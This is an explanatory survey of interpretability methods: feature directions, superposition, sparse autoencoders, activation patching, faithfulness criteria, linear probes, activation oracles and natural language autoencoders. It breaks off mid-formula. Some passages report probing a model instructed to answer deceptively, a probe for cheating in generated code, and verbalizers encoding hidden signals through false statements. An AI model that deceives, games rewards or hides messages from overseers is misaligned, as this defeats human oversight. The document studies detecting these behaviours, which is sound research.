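# How Latent Features Combine to Produce Model Predictions, and Whether Interpretations of Them Are Faithful

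## Features inside a network and the meaning of a faithful explanation

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and returns a score for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. It computes these scores through billions of multiplications and additions. Anyone who has the model's weights can record every one of these operations, but the complete record explains very little. Interpretability researchers try to turn it into an explanation a person can follow, usually by finding quantities inside the network that stand for recognisable properties, such as "this text is about Paris", and working out how they jointly produce the prediction. Errors in the explanation are hard to notice because a wrong explanation may still predict the right output. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes the computation the model actually performs.

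### From text to scores

Most current language models are transformers. For every token position in the input, a transformer computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and revises it layer after layer. The vector at one layer and one position, for one input, is an activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stressed that all the revising happens by addition. They call the running vector the residual stream, and at layer $\ell$ it equals

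$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding (the vector that the model looks up for the token itself) and the other terms are the outputs of the two blocks in each layer. The stream does no processing of its own. A block takes a linear projection of it, computes something, and adds the result back. Whatever a block has added stays there unless a later block adds its negative. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in front of each block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat that step as roughly one extra factor per input, which reweights the terms and leaves the sum intact.

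An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, takes the weighted average of a projection of the vectors there, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head might move information from "Tower" to "in".

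An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the block's neurons.

The model multiplies the last activation by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

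A transformer adds the outputs of its blocks, but it is not a linear model, because each block's output depends nonlinearly on the sum it receives. This nonlinearity makes it hard to work out how pieces of information combine.

### Features as directions

Single neurons sometimes represent one property, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The residual stream also has no natural coordinates, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Most researchers therefore look for directions instead of neurons. A feature, in this sense, is a direction $d$ in activation space that represents one property, with a strength $z$ that varies by input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if its active features add up to $z_1 d_1 + z_2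 d_2 + \dots$ The strengths can be complicated nonlinear functions of the text, as long as the activation is a linear function of the strengths.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store properties as linear directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates a strong version (all features are linear directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version looks false because language models represent some features, such as the days of the week, on a circle, which requires more than one direction. Plenty of evidence supports the weak version, but finding a direction for one property does not establish that another property has one.

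In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that transformers have linear features, despite being deep and nonlinear, because they contain linear maps. The unembedding computes each logit as a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the last activation, so a property that it can pick up in every context must show along a fixed direction. To test the argument, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with an MLP in place of the unembedding. The transformer reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear classifier on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs the network still arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear classifier succeeded in exactly those runs. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect linear features where a linear map reads the information, but less reason where only a nonlinear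 block does.

A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues showed in toy models that a network can store more than $n$ features by letting their directions overlap. They call this superposition. Their network compresses a list of feature strengths into a shorter vector and is trained to reconstruct the list, with a ReLU at the end. With five features and two dimensions, when all five features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse (mostly zero), it stored more than two.

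An example with five features in two dimensions shows why sparsity matters. The features are represented by directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle and numbered in order. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, projecting the activation onto direction 1 gives 1. Projecting it onto the two neighbouring directions gives 0.31, and onto the other two −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each projection and applying a ReLU leaves only feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their sum points exactly along direction 2, where the projection is 0.62, while the projections onto directions 1 and 3 drop to 0.19. After the same subtraction and ReLU, the output contains only feature 2, which is inactive, and misses the two active features. Researchers call this leakage between features interference, and a network can tolerate it only if features are rarely active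 together.

Researchers don't yet know how much large language models rely on superposition. Polysemantic neurons are the usual evidence for it, but Barez and colleagues note that they can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

If directions overlap and nobody knows them in advance, somebody has to estimate them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that researchers train on a large stock of activations from one place in the model. It rewrites each activation as

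$$h = \sum_i z_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

Here the $d_i$ are a learned dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as $h$ has dimensions. The $z_i$ are their strengths, nearly all zero for any one input, and $\varepsilon$ is the error left by the active features. The sum often includes a constant offset too. A standard SAE is trained to minimise $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$, where $\lambda$ controls how heavily the strengths are penalised. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states the linear hypothesis in the same form but without the error, as a fixed matrix of $M$ directions times a list of non-negative strengths, at most $K$ of them above zero. The hypothesis is a claim about the model's own features, which an SAE estimates.

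The penalty strongly affects the estimate. Suppose the dictionary contains $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation is $(1.6, 0.8)$. This equals both $d_1 + d_3$ and $1.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2$ exactly. Each sum has two active features, and nothing in the activation favours either. The strengths add up to 2.0 in the first sum and 2.4 in the second, so the first has the lower training loss. The penalty also shrinks the strengths. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the minimum lies at about 0.97 each rather than 1, and the shortfall goes into $\varepsilon$. The SAE's loss contains no information about whether the rest of the model treats this activation as $d_1$ plus $d_3$.

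### Changing an activation and watching the output

To find out, researchers interfere with the model while it runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the main technique with two sentences. After "The Eiffel Tower is in" the model should answer "Paris", and after "The Colosseum is in" it should answer "Rome". Take the Colosseum sentence as the base input and the Eiffel Tower sentence as the source input. Patching then needs three runs:

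1. Run the model on the source and store its activations.
2. Run it on the base and record the output.
3. Run it on the base again, but overwrite one activation, or one part of it, with the stored value from the source. Everything downstream recomputes from there.

If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the overwritten part carries something that matters to the answer. The usual yardstick is the logit difference, LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"), which Zhang and Nanda rescale so that 0 means no change from the base and 1 means the full source behaviour:

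$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{base}}}$$

With made-up values of −4 for the base, +4 for the source and +2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

Measuring patching effects by the probability of "Paris" can make two features that merely add appear to reinforce each other. Suppose Paris and Rome are the only candidates, and two successive patches each raise the logit difference between them by 2, starting from −4. The first patch raises the probability of Paris from 0.02 to 0.12, and the second raises it from 0.12 to 0.50. The second effect looks almost four times as large in probability, although the two are equal in logits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the general point that most patching effects add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold. Zhang and Nanda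 also found that measuring probability can miss components that push against the right answer.

The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether it is sufficient for "Paris", and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the model outputs "Paris" whenever at least one of two heads supplies the right signal. Copying one head's output into the Colosseum run then produces "Paris", but replacing that head's output in the Eiffel Tower run changes nothing because the other head still supplies the signal. Someone who ran only the second experiment would wrongly conclude that the head is irrelevant.

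Ablation, a cruder method than patching, removes a component or feature by setting it to zero, its average, or its value on another input. If the model never produces a zero there in normal operation, the damage partly reflects how unusual that value is. Zhang and Nanda ran into a similar problem with base inputs. In GPT-2 XL, an older language model, they compared swapping in another landmark or name with adding random noise to the embedding of the original one. With noise, importance clearly peaked in the MLP blocks around layer 16, at two to five times the height of the barely visible peak with swapping. They suspect that noise pushes the model outside its normal range, and they recommend swapping.

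### Four questions that are easy to confuse

These tools answer different questions, and people often mistake a result on one question for a result on another. We can see the differences in a tiny network whose activation holds three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1, and whose output is $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$.

- Is the information present? For all three numbers, yes. A probe, which is a simple model that predicts a property from an activation, would recover $c$ as easily as $a$.
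- Does the model use it? Changing $c$ never changes the output, so $c$ is present and idle. Patching or ablation would reveal this, and a probe would not.
- How does it combine with other information? Starting from zeros, switching on $a$ alone gives 0, and so does switching on $b$ alone. Switching on both gives 1. No sum of separate effects produces that.
- Does the account describe the steps taken? Someone might propose that the network multiplies $a$ by $b$. This gives the right output for all eight possible inputs, and it is still false: the network adds, subtracts 1 and cuts off at zero. At $a = b = 0.5$ the product is 0.25 and the network's output is 0.

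### Faithful, plausible and merely matching

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the field's standard warning against confusing plausible explanations with faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Both terms were already in use, but Jacovi and Goldberg objected that researchers conflated them. As an example of the harm, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that is unrelated to how the model made the prediction.

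They also argue that human approval cannot show that an explanation is faithful, even when the explanation demonstrably helps. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

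A more objective test is to check whether the explanation, run as a procedure of its own, gives the same outputs as the model. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this test to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Sorting algorithms show what is wrong with it. Selection sort repeatedly swaps the smallest remaining number into the next free place. Insertion sort takes the numbers from left to right and slots each one into position among those before it. Here are both at work on the same list:

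| | Selection sort | Insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 4 3 1 | 2 4 3 1 |
| After step 1 | 1 4 3 2 | 2 4 3 1 |
| After step 2 | 1 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 1 |
| After step 3 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |

Selection sort and insertion sort give the same output for this list and every other, so testing inputs and outputs can't tell them apart. Changing a number partway through the sort can reveal the difference. If we overwrite the first number with a 9 after step 1, selection sort finishes with 9 2 3 4, because it never returns to a place it has filled, while insertion sort finishes with 1 3 9 4. We need to know which algorithm is running to predict what happens when part of the process breaks, or to change the process on purpose.

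Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer closely match the model's own over some distribution of inputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls the corresponding property mechanistic faithfulness and also uses sorting as his example. He adds that if two sorting algorithms had to have the same memory contents after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm.

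That standard is hard to apply to neural networks, partly because it is unclear what counts as a step. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that a model's layers may not correspond to meaningful units of computation. An explanation can also match the model before and after a block but describe a different mechanism inside it. Olah raises this concern about transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that predict an MLP block's output from its input through a few active features.

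Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that strict faithfulness would probably never be found and asked for graded measures. Gauderis and colleagues add that any such measure is relative to a set of inputs. For example, the multiplication account of the tiny network has perfect behavioural faithfulness when the inputs are only zeros and ones, but not when they include fractions.

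In practice, researchers rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) attributes most of the variety to the requirement itself, which is incomplete, so researchers fill it in differently. Still, in the prominent tests it compares, researchers alter either the features that an explanation names or all the others, then score the change in the model's output. This is stricter than comparing outputs on ordinary inputs, but it does not compare intermediate steps, so an explanation can pass and still have those steps wrong.

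## What a linear probe reads and what the model uses

A language model's activations may contain information that the model never uses, like the number $c$ in the tiny network above. Nobody knows beforehand which properties go unused, and a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses a property. Even when the model does use it, one common way of fitting probes tends to pick out a direction the model ignores instead of the one it uses in the same activation.

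### Fitting a probe

To fit a probe, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand inputs, records the activation at one place, and labels each input with the true value of some property, such as the birth year of the person it names. A linear probe predicts that value as

$$\hat f = w^\top h + b$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. Ridge regression minimises that sum plus $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, a penalty on large weights. For yes-or-no properties researchers mostly use logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability. The model itself stays fixed throughout. Afterwards, people often treat $w$ as the feature direction for the property.

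If the probe also predicts well on new inputs, a weighted sum of the activations at that place in the network is enough to recover the property.

A probe with thousands of weights can also score well by memorising labels. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which fit the same kind of probe to arbitrary labels, such as a random category for every word in the vocabulary. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) describes these tasks as a check on whether a probe reflects the representation or its own capacity. If the probe reaches 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, the 95% is weak evidence about the model.

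Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, tests the model instead of the probe. They removed the information a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. For a single direction, the simplest removal is

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

after which $w^\top h'$ is zero for every input. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, summarise the result: a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the property matters to the task. They add that later researchers asked for removals to be both complete and selective. A removal that misses a second copy of the information makes an important property look idle, and one that damages something else makes an idle property look important.

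### Decodable for some other reason

Sometimes a probe detects a real signal that the researcher mislabels. Han and colleagues suspected that when a probe predicts a language model's final answer halfway through its written reasoning, it is detecting the candidate's name the model is about to write, which the activation has to encode, rather than an answer already settled. They took puzzles with several candidate answers, recorded the activation just before the reasoning mentioned a wrong candidate, and trained the same kind of small probe to predict either the next name or the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, against about 23% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, little better than the 19% for guessing. Accuracy on the final answer was also near chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its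 conclusion, and reached 86% one token before.

Han and colleagues also report the opposite result. In Qwen3-8B, on general-knowledge questions, a probe that took all the preceding reasoning as input recovered the final answer more easily than the next name. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so we can't tell which difference reversed the order.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason by feeding internal vectors back in as input instead of writing out text. Earlier researchers had decoded the intermediate results of arithmetic problems from these vectors and concluded that the models use the vectors as a scratchpad. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model on the same schedule as one of these models, but replaced the feedback with learned filler tokens. They could decode the intermediate results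 from the control model more often than from CODI, the model on which the scratchpad claim was based.

Removing the vectors altogether barely changed the accuracy of a model called Coconut on a task about following links through a graph, which went from 98.0% to 97.8%. On arithmetic, its accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. A variant of Coconut trained with a scrambled schedule improved at arithmetic without its vectors, from 30.8% to 39.1%. So finding intermediate results in a model's vectors was a poor guide to whether the model needed those vectors.

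### Why the best-fitting probe can point the wrong way

Even when the model uses the property and the probe has the right label, the fitted direction can be wrong. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) gives a short derivation of why this happens.

Describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal directions, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. Subtract the averages from the activations and the target, so that the constant $b$ drops out. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the squared error has no cross terms and each direction's weight has its own separate minimisation. Write $z_j$ for the coordinate of input $j$ along one principal direction and $f_j$ for the target. The weight on that direction minimises

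$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\left(\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda\right) = \sum_j z_j f_j$, and dividing both sides by $n$ gives

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where the covariance is between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is the coordinate's own. With no penalty, the denominator is the variance alone. A direction in which activations hardly vary can then get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance.

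Take one direction that the model uses and one that it doesn't:

| Direction | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight, no penalty | Weight, $\lambda/n = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Unused | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

Adding the penalty reduces the angle between the probe's direction and the one the model uses from 89 degrees to about 2 degrees. But the probe without the penalty fits slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.74 against 0.75 if the target has variance 1, so anyone choosing between the two by fit would pick the wrong one.

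The difference shows up when someone uses the probe to change the model's output. The smallest change to the activation that raises the unpenalised probe's prediction by 1 is a step of 0.1 along the unused direction and 0.0025 along the used one, which would hardly affect the model's output. For the ridge probe, the smallest such change moves the activation about 4.1 along the used direction.

An unused direction can have a covariance of 0.001 by chance alone. The typical size of a chance covariance is the product of the two standard deviations divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which for this direction and 100 inputs is $0.01 \times 1 / 10 = 0.001$. More data reduces it slowly. With 10,000 inputs, the chance covariance falls to 0.0001 and the weight to 1, which is still four times the weight on the used direction. A real activation has thousands of principal directions, and many of them may vary this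 little.

As $\lambda$ grows, the ridge weights become proportional to the covariances with the target, so even a high-variance direction gets no weight if it is unrelated to the target. But the derivation doesn't guarantee that ridge regression finds the direction the model uses. If a model represented a property along a direction with very low variance, the penalty would suppress that direction too.

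### Decoding and steering on two testbeds

Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues tested this in two networks where they could calculate the correct output after a change. The first is a four-layer transformer that other researchers had trained on Mess3, an artificial process with three hidden states that emits a symbol at each step. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. The probe's target is these three probabilities, which exactly determine the correct prediction for the next symbol. The researchers could therefore move the probe's readout to chosen values and compare the network's output with the correct one.

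The second is the language model Llama-2-7B, given 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", where the next digit gives the decade. The researchers recorded the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name. To test a direction, they replaced the component of one person's activation along that direction with the component from a second person's. If the model uses the direction for birth years, its prediction should change to the second person's decade.

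They compared an ordinary probe, a ridge probe, and a direction from distributed alignment search, which trains a direction on the results of such swaps. In the table below, probe loss is the mean squared error in decoding the property. Intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the output after the change and the output the change should produce.

| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to the intervention-trained direction |
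|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Ordinary | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Mess3 | Intervention-trained | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Intervention-trained | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both networks, the ordinary probe is the best of the three directions for decoding and the worst for steering. On Llama, steering with it gives a loss of 13.7, the same as not intervening. The other two directions roughly halve that loss, so they give partial control. A loss of 7.1 still corresponds to a typical miss of about 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 without intervention.

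Testing the probes on new inputs is the usual safeguard, but it reveals the problem in only one of the two networks. On Llama, the ordinary probe's loss rose from 0.05 on its training inputs to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's barely changed. On Mess3, the ordinary probe still decoded new inputs about ten times better than the ridge probe, yet it still had almost no effect on the output. Chance covariance can't fully explain the Mess3 result, because the main Mess3 dataset contains every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. A single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues leave open where that direction's covariance with the target comes from.

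On Llama, the researchers used distributed alignment search to test whether the directions with large weights matter in combination, even if they do nothing one at a time. The search found no effective combination of the 100 most heavily weighted directions, though these hold only about a third of the probe's squared weight.

The researchers chose $\lambda$ by intervention loss, which they also used to evaluate the probes, so the results in the table somewhat favour ridge regression. Choosing $\lambda$ by prediction on new inputs, as is usual, would have selected the wrong probe on Mess3. Still, the researchers were choosing among only about a dozen probes, each fitted for decoding alone. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a probe 26 degrees from the intervention-trained direction has probably captured something the model uses.

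They recommend trying a range of penalties and keeping the one that steers best. This requires knowing what the output should be after the change, which is much harder to specify for properties such as honesty than for a birth year. The evidence covers only one language model and one property, and the derivation applies to numerical targets, whereas most probes in practice are logistic.

### A truth probe split into features

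Even a direction that affects the output may be a poor guide to which features matter. Tiwari and colleagues studied this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model a factual statement with an instruction to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". Their probe is a direction in layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. When they removed the whole direction, 18% of the answers flipped, so the model depends on it.

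They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to decompose the direction, and ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking was by how closely a feature's direction $d_i$ lines up with the probe, $|w^\top d_i|$. The second was by how steeply the difference between the "True" and "False" logits changes with the feature's strength, a type of gradient measure covered in a later section. The rankings had little in common. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both, though that is well above the 0.6 expected by chance.

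To see which features affect the answer, they subtracted $z_i d_i$ from the activation for each feature in a set and let the model carry on. "Shared" features are high in both rankings, and "probe-only" features are high in the probe's ranking alone. The table gives the share of answers that flipped:

| Features removed | Main experiment | Average of five reruns | Rankings from one half of the data, test on the other |
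|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 13% (16 features) to 27% (54 features) | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Probe-only | 6% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The model always continued to answer "True" or "False", so the flips don't come from a general breakdown. Removing probe-only features shifted the probe's readout about five times as far as removing shared ones did, but flipped fewer answers. The gap in flip rates is smaller on fresh data, where removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%, compared with the headline figures of 27% and 6%. Removing probe-only features also clearly has a larger effect than removing random ones. Removing more shared features doesn't always flip more answers. The rate peaked at 31% with 96 features and dropped to 10% with 126, because the lowest-ranked ones push the answer the other way.

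Part of the explanation is that alignment with the probe ignores how strongly a feature fires. A feature with alignment 0.9 and strength 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's readout, while one with alignment 0.3 and strength 5 adds 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues took strength into account in selecting 16 features, removing those features flipped 17.6% of the answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. Only three of them were among the 16 best-aligned features. The probe's weights therefore held useful information, but only in combination with the activations.

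The shared features push towards the answer "True", whether or not it is correct, so it would also be a mistake to call them "honesty features". In a run on 800 statements, removing 16 of these features flipped 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

A counterexample from one task and one model is enough to show that we can't safely assume the features closest to a probe are the ones the model uses. We can't estimate from it how often that assumption fails or by how much, and two side experiments suggest that the answer will vary. In the first, a logistic probe on the same task kept a training accuracy of at least 98% at every penalty tried, yet its 30 most important features changed almost completely between no penalty and the strongest one. The second used a probe for cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B. The sparse autoencoder captured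 only 26% of that probe's signal and left the other 74% in the error term, so removing features barely changed the probe's predictions on the original activations.

### Readers that answer in words

A linear probe can find only a property that someone thought to label. Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in ordinary language. This language model is far more flexible than a probe's weighted sum, but its description of what an activation contains still doesn't show how the original model uses that information.

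Activation oracles, from Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, answer questions about activations. The researchers put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?". After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation $v$ to the oracle's own vector $h$ at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

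Training then uses about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the tokens before or after the activation. All the correct answers come from text.

The oracle might reconstruct the input text from the activation and answer as any reader of that text would, a problem researchers call text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) proposes a control in which a separate model is trained to recover the input text from the activation, and an ordinary language model then answers from the recovered text. If the language model does as well as the oracle, the oracle's answers are not evidence of anything beyond the text.

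Karvonen and colleagues therefore also tested information that never appears in the input. They used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They also trained models on biographies of invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. The oracle got about 14% of the facts right for open models, up from 5% without training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These results show that the oracle extracts some information from the activations, but Karvonen and colleagues note that it often guesses wrongly, does not express uncertainty, and does not expose the mechanism behind its answers.

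Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training data, but the oracles' answers still often included made-up information. Asking each question ten times and keeping only answers that at least eight attempts agree on helps a good deal. In one version of the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but it also meant discarding four fifths of the cases. Oracles trained further on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

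Natural language autoencoders need no questions or labelled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. A verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into text, and a reconstructor turns that text back into an activation $\hat h$. Both learn to reduce $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$, the verbalizer by reinforcement learning with the negative reconstruction error as its reward. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude and penalise the verbalizer for drifting far from that starting point. The finished autoencoders capture 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

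Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies the activation. In the tiny network with output $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, the text "$a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 1" allows perfect reconstruction, but it includes $c$, which the network ignores, and omits how $a$ and $b$ combine. A text doesn't have to be true to allow reconstruction. If the verbalizer wrote "the mirror is red" whenever $a$ is 1, a reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to set $a$ to 1 when given that text.

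In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this kind in small experiments on artificial texts with known facts. The verbalizer made false statements that the reconstruction depended on, and a separately trained reconstructor could make little use of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against codes in word choice or order, but weaker evidence against false statements used as signals, because a false statement keeps its meaning when translated.

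In an autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, Dingeto reversed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that only about 2% affected the reconstruction. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive, but it suggests that the reconstruction depends mostly on the description's overall gist. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked descriptions against their source texts. In four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, more than 75% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Even so, a language model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

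Studies disagree somewhat about whether training makes this worse. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models and found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs on Claude models and found that the rate stayed roughly flat. The two groups used different models and different judges, so they could both be right. Lek and colleagues' measure may also count a correct description of a word the model is planning to write as unsupported, because the word isn't in the text yet.

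A more direct check is whether a description helps someone predict what the model would do if the input changed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) sets up this test for oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that a method that reconstructs activations better does not necessarily reconstruct behaviour better. It also cites a 2026 result that tools that read activations did not improve such predictions beyond what the model's written reasoning already allowed.

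Interventions provide the best evidence that these descriptions capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house".

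The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have made the model more likely to output that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model was asked for an odd number and given a hint that even numbers earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model more likely to give an odd number, though the edit didn't mention any number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state influences the choice, but they point out that this state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and that the intervention would have the same effect in each case.

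## Interventions that succeed by the wrong route

If patching part of an activation changes the output as expected, then that part can affect the output. This is weaker evidence that the model normally uses that part, because the model may never produce the patched activation by itself. This matters most when researchers train the intervention to succeed, as in distributed alignment search.

### Patching a single direction

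Subspace patching replaces only part of an activation. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

The patched activation takes its projection onto $v$ from the source input and its perpendicular component from the base input. Suppose the base activation is $(1, 3)$, the source activation is $(6, 3)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The projections are 3 and 6, so the patch adds $3v = (1.8, 2.4)$ to the base activation and gives $(2.8, 5.4)$. The second coordinate changes from 3 to 5.4, even though it was 3 on both inputs.

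Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds $v$ by training:

1. Collect pairs of inputs that differ in one property, and work out what the model should output on the base input if the property had its source value.
2. Start from a random direction, patch along it and compute the loss $-\log p(\text{expected output})$.
3. Adjust the direction by gradient descent to reduce the loss, leaving the model's weights alone, and repeat over many pairs.
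4. Test the finished direction on new pairs.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activation space and patches several dimensions at once by swapping the first few rotated coordinates with those from another input. Researchers usually score the patch by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs on which the patched model gives the expected output.

### How a part can have more effect than the whole

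Suppose the activation changes by $\Delta = (1, 1)$ between base and source, and the gradient of the output is $w = (2, -1)$. Patching the whole activation changes the output by $2 - 1 = 1$. Patching only the second coordinate changes it by −1, and patching only the first changes it by 2, which is twice the effect of patching the whole activation.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, work out when this happens. To first order, meaning that the output is treated as linear over the range of the patch, patching along a unit direction $d$ has the effect

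$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

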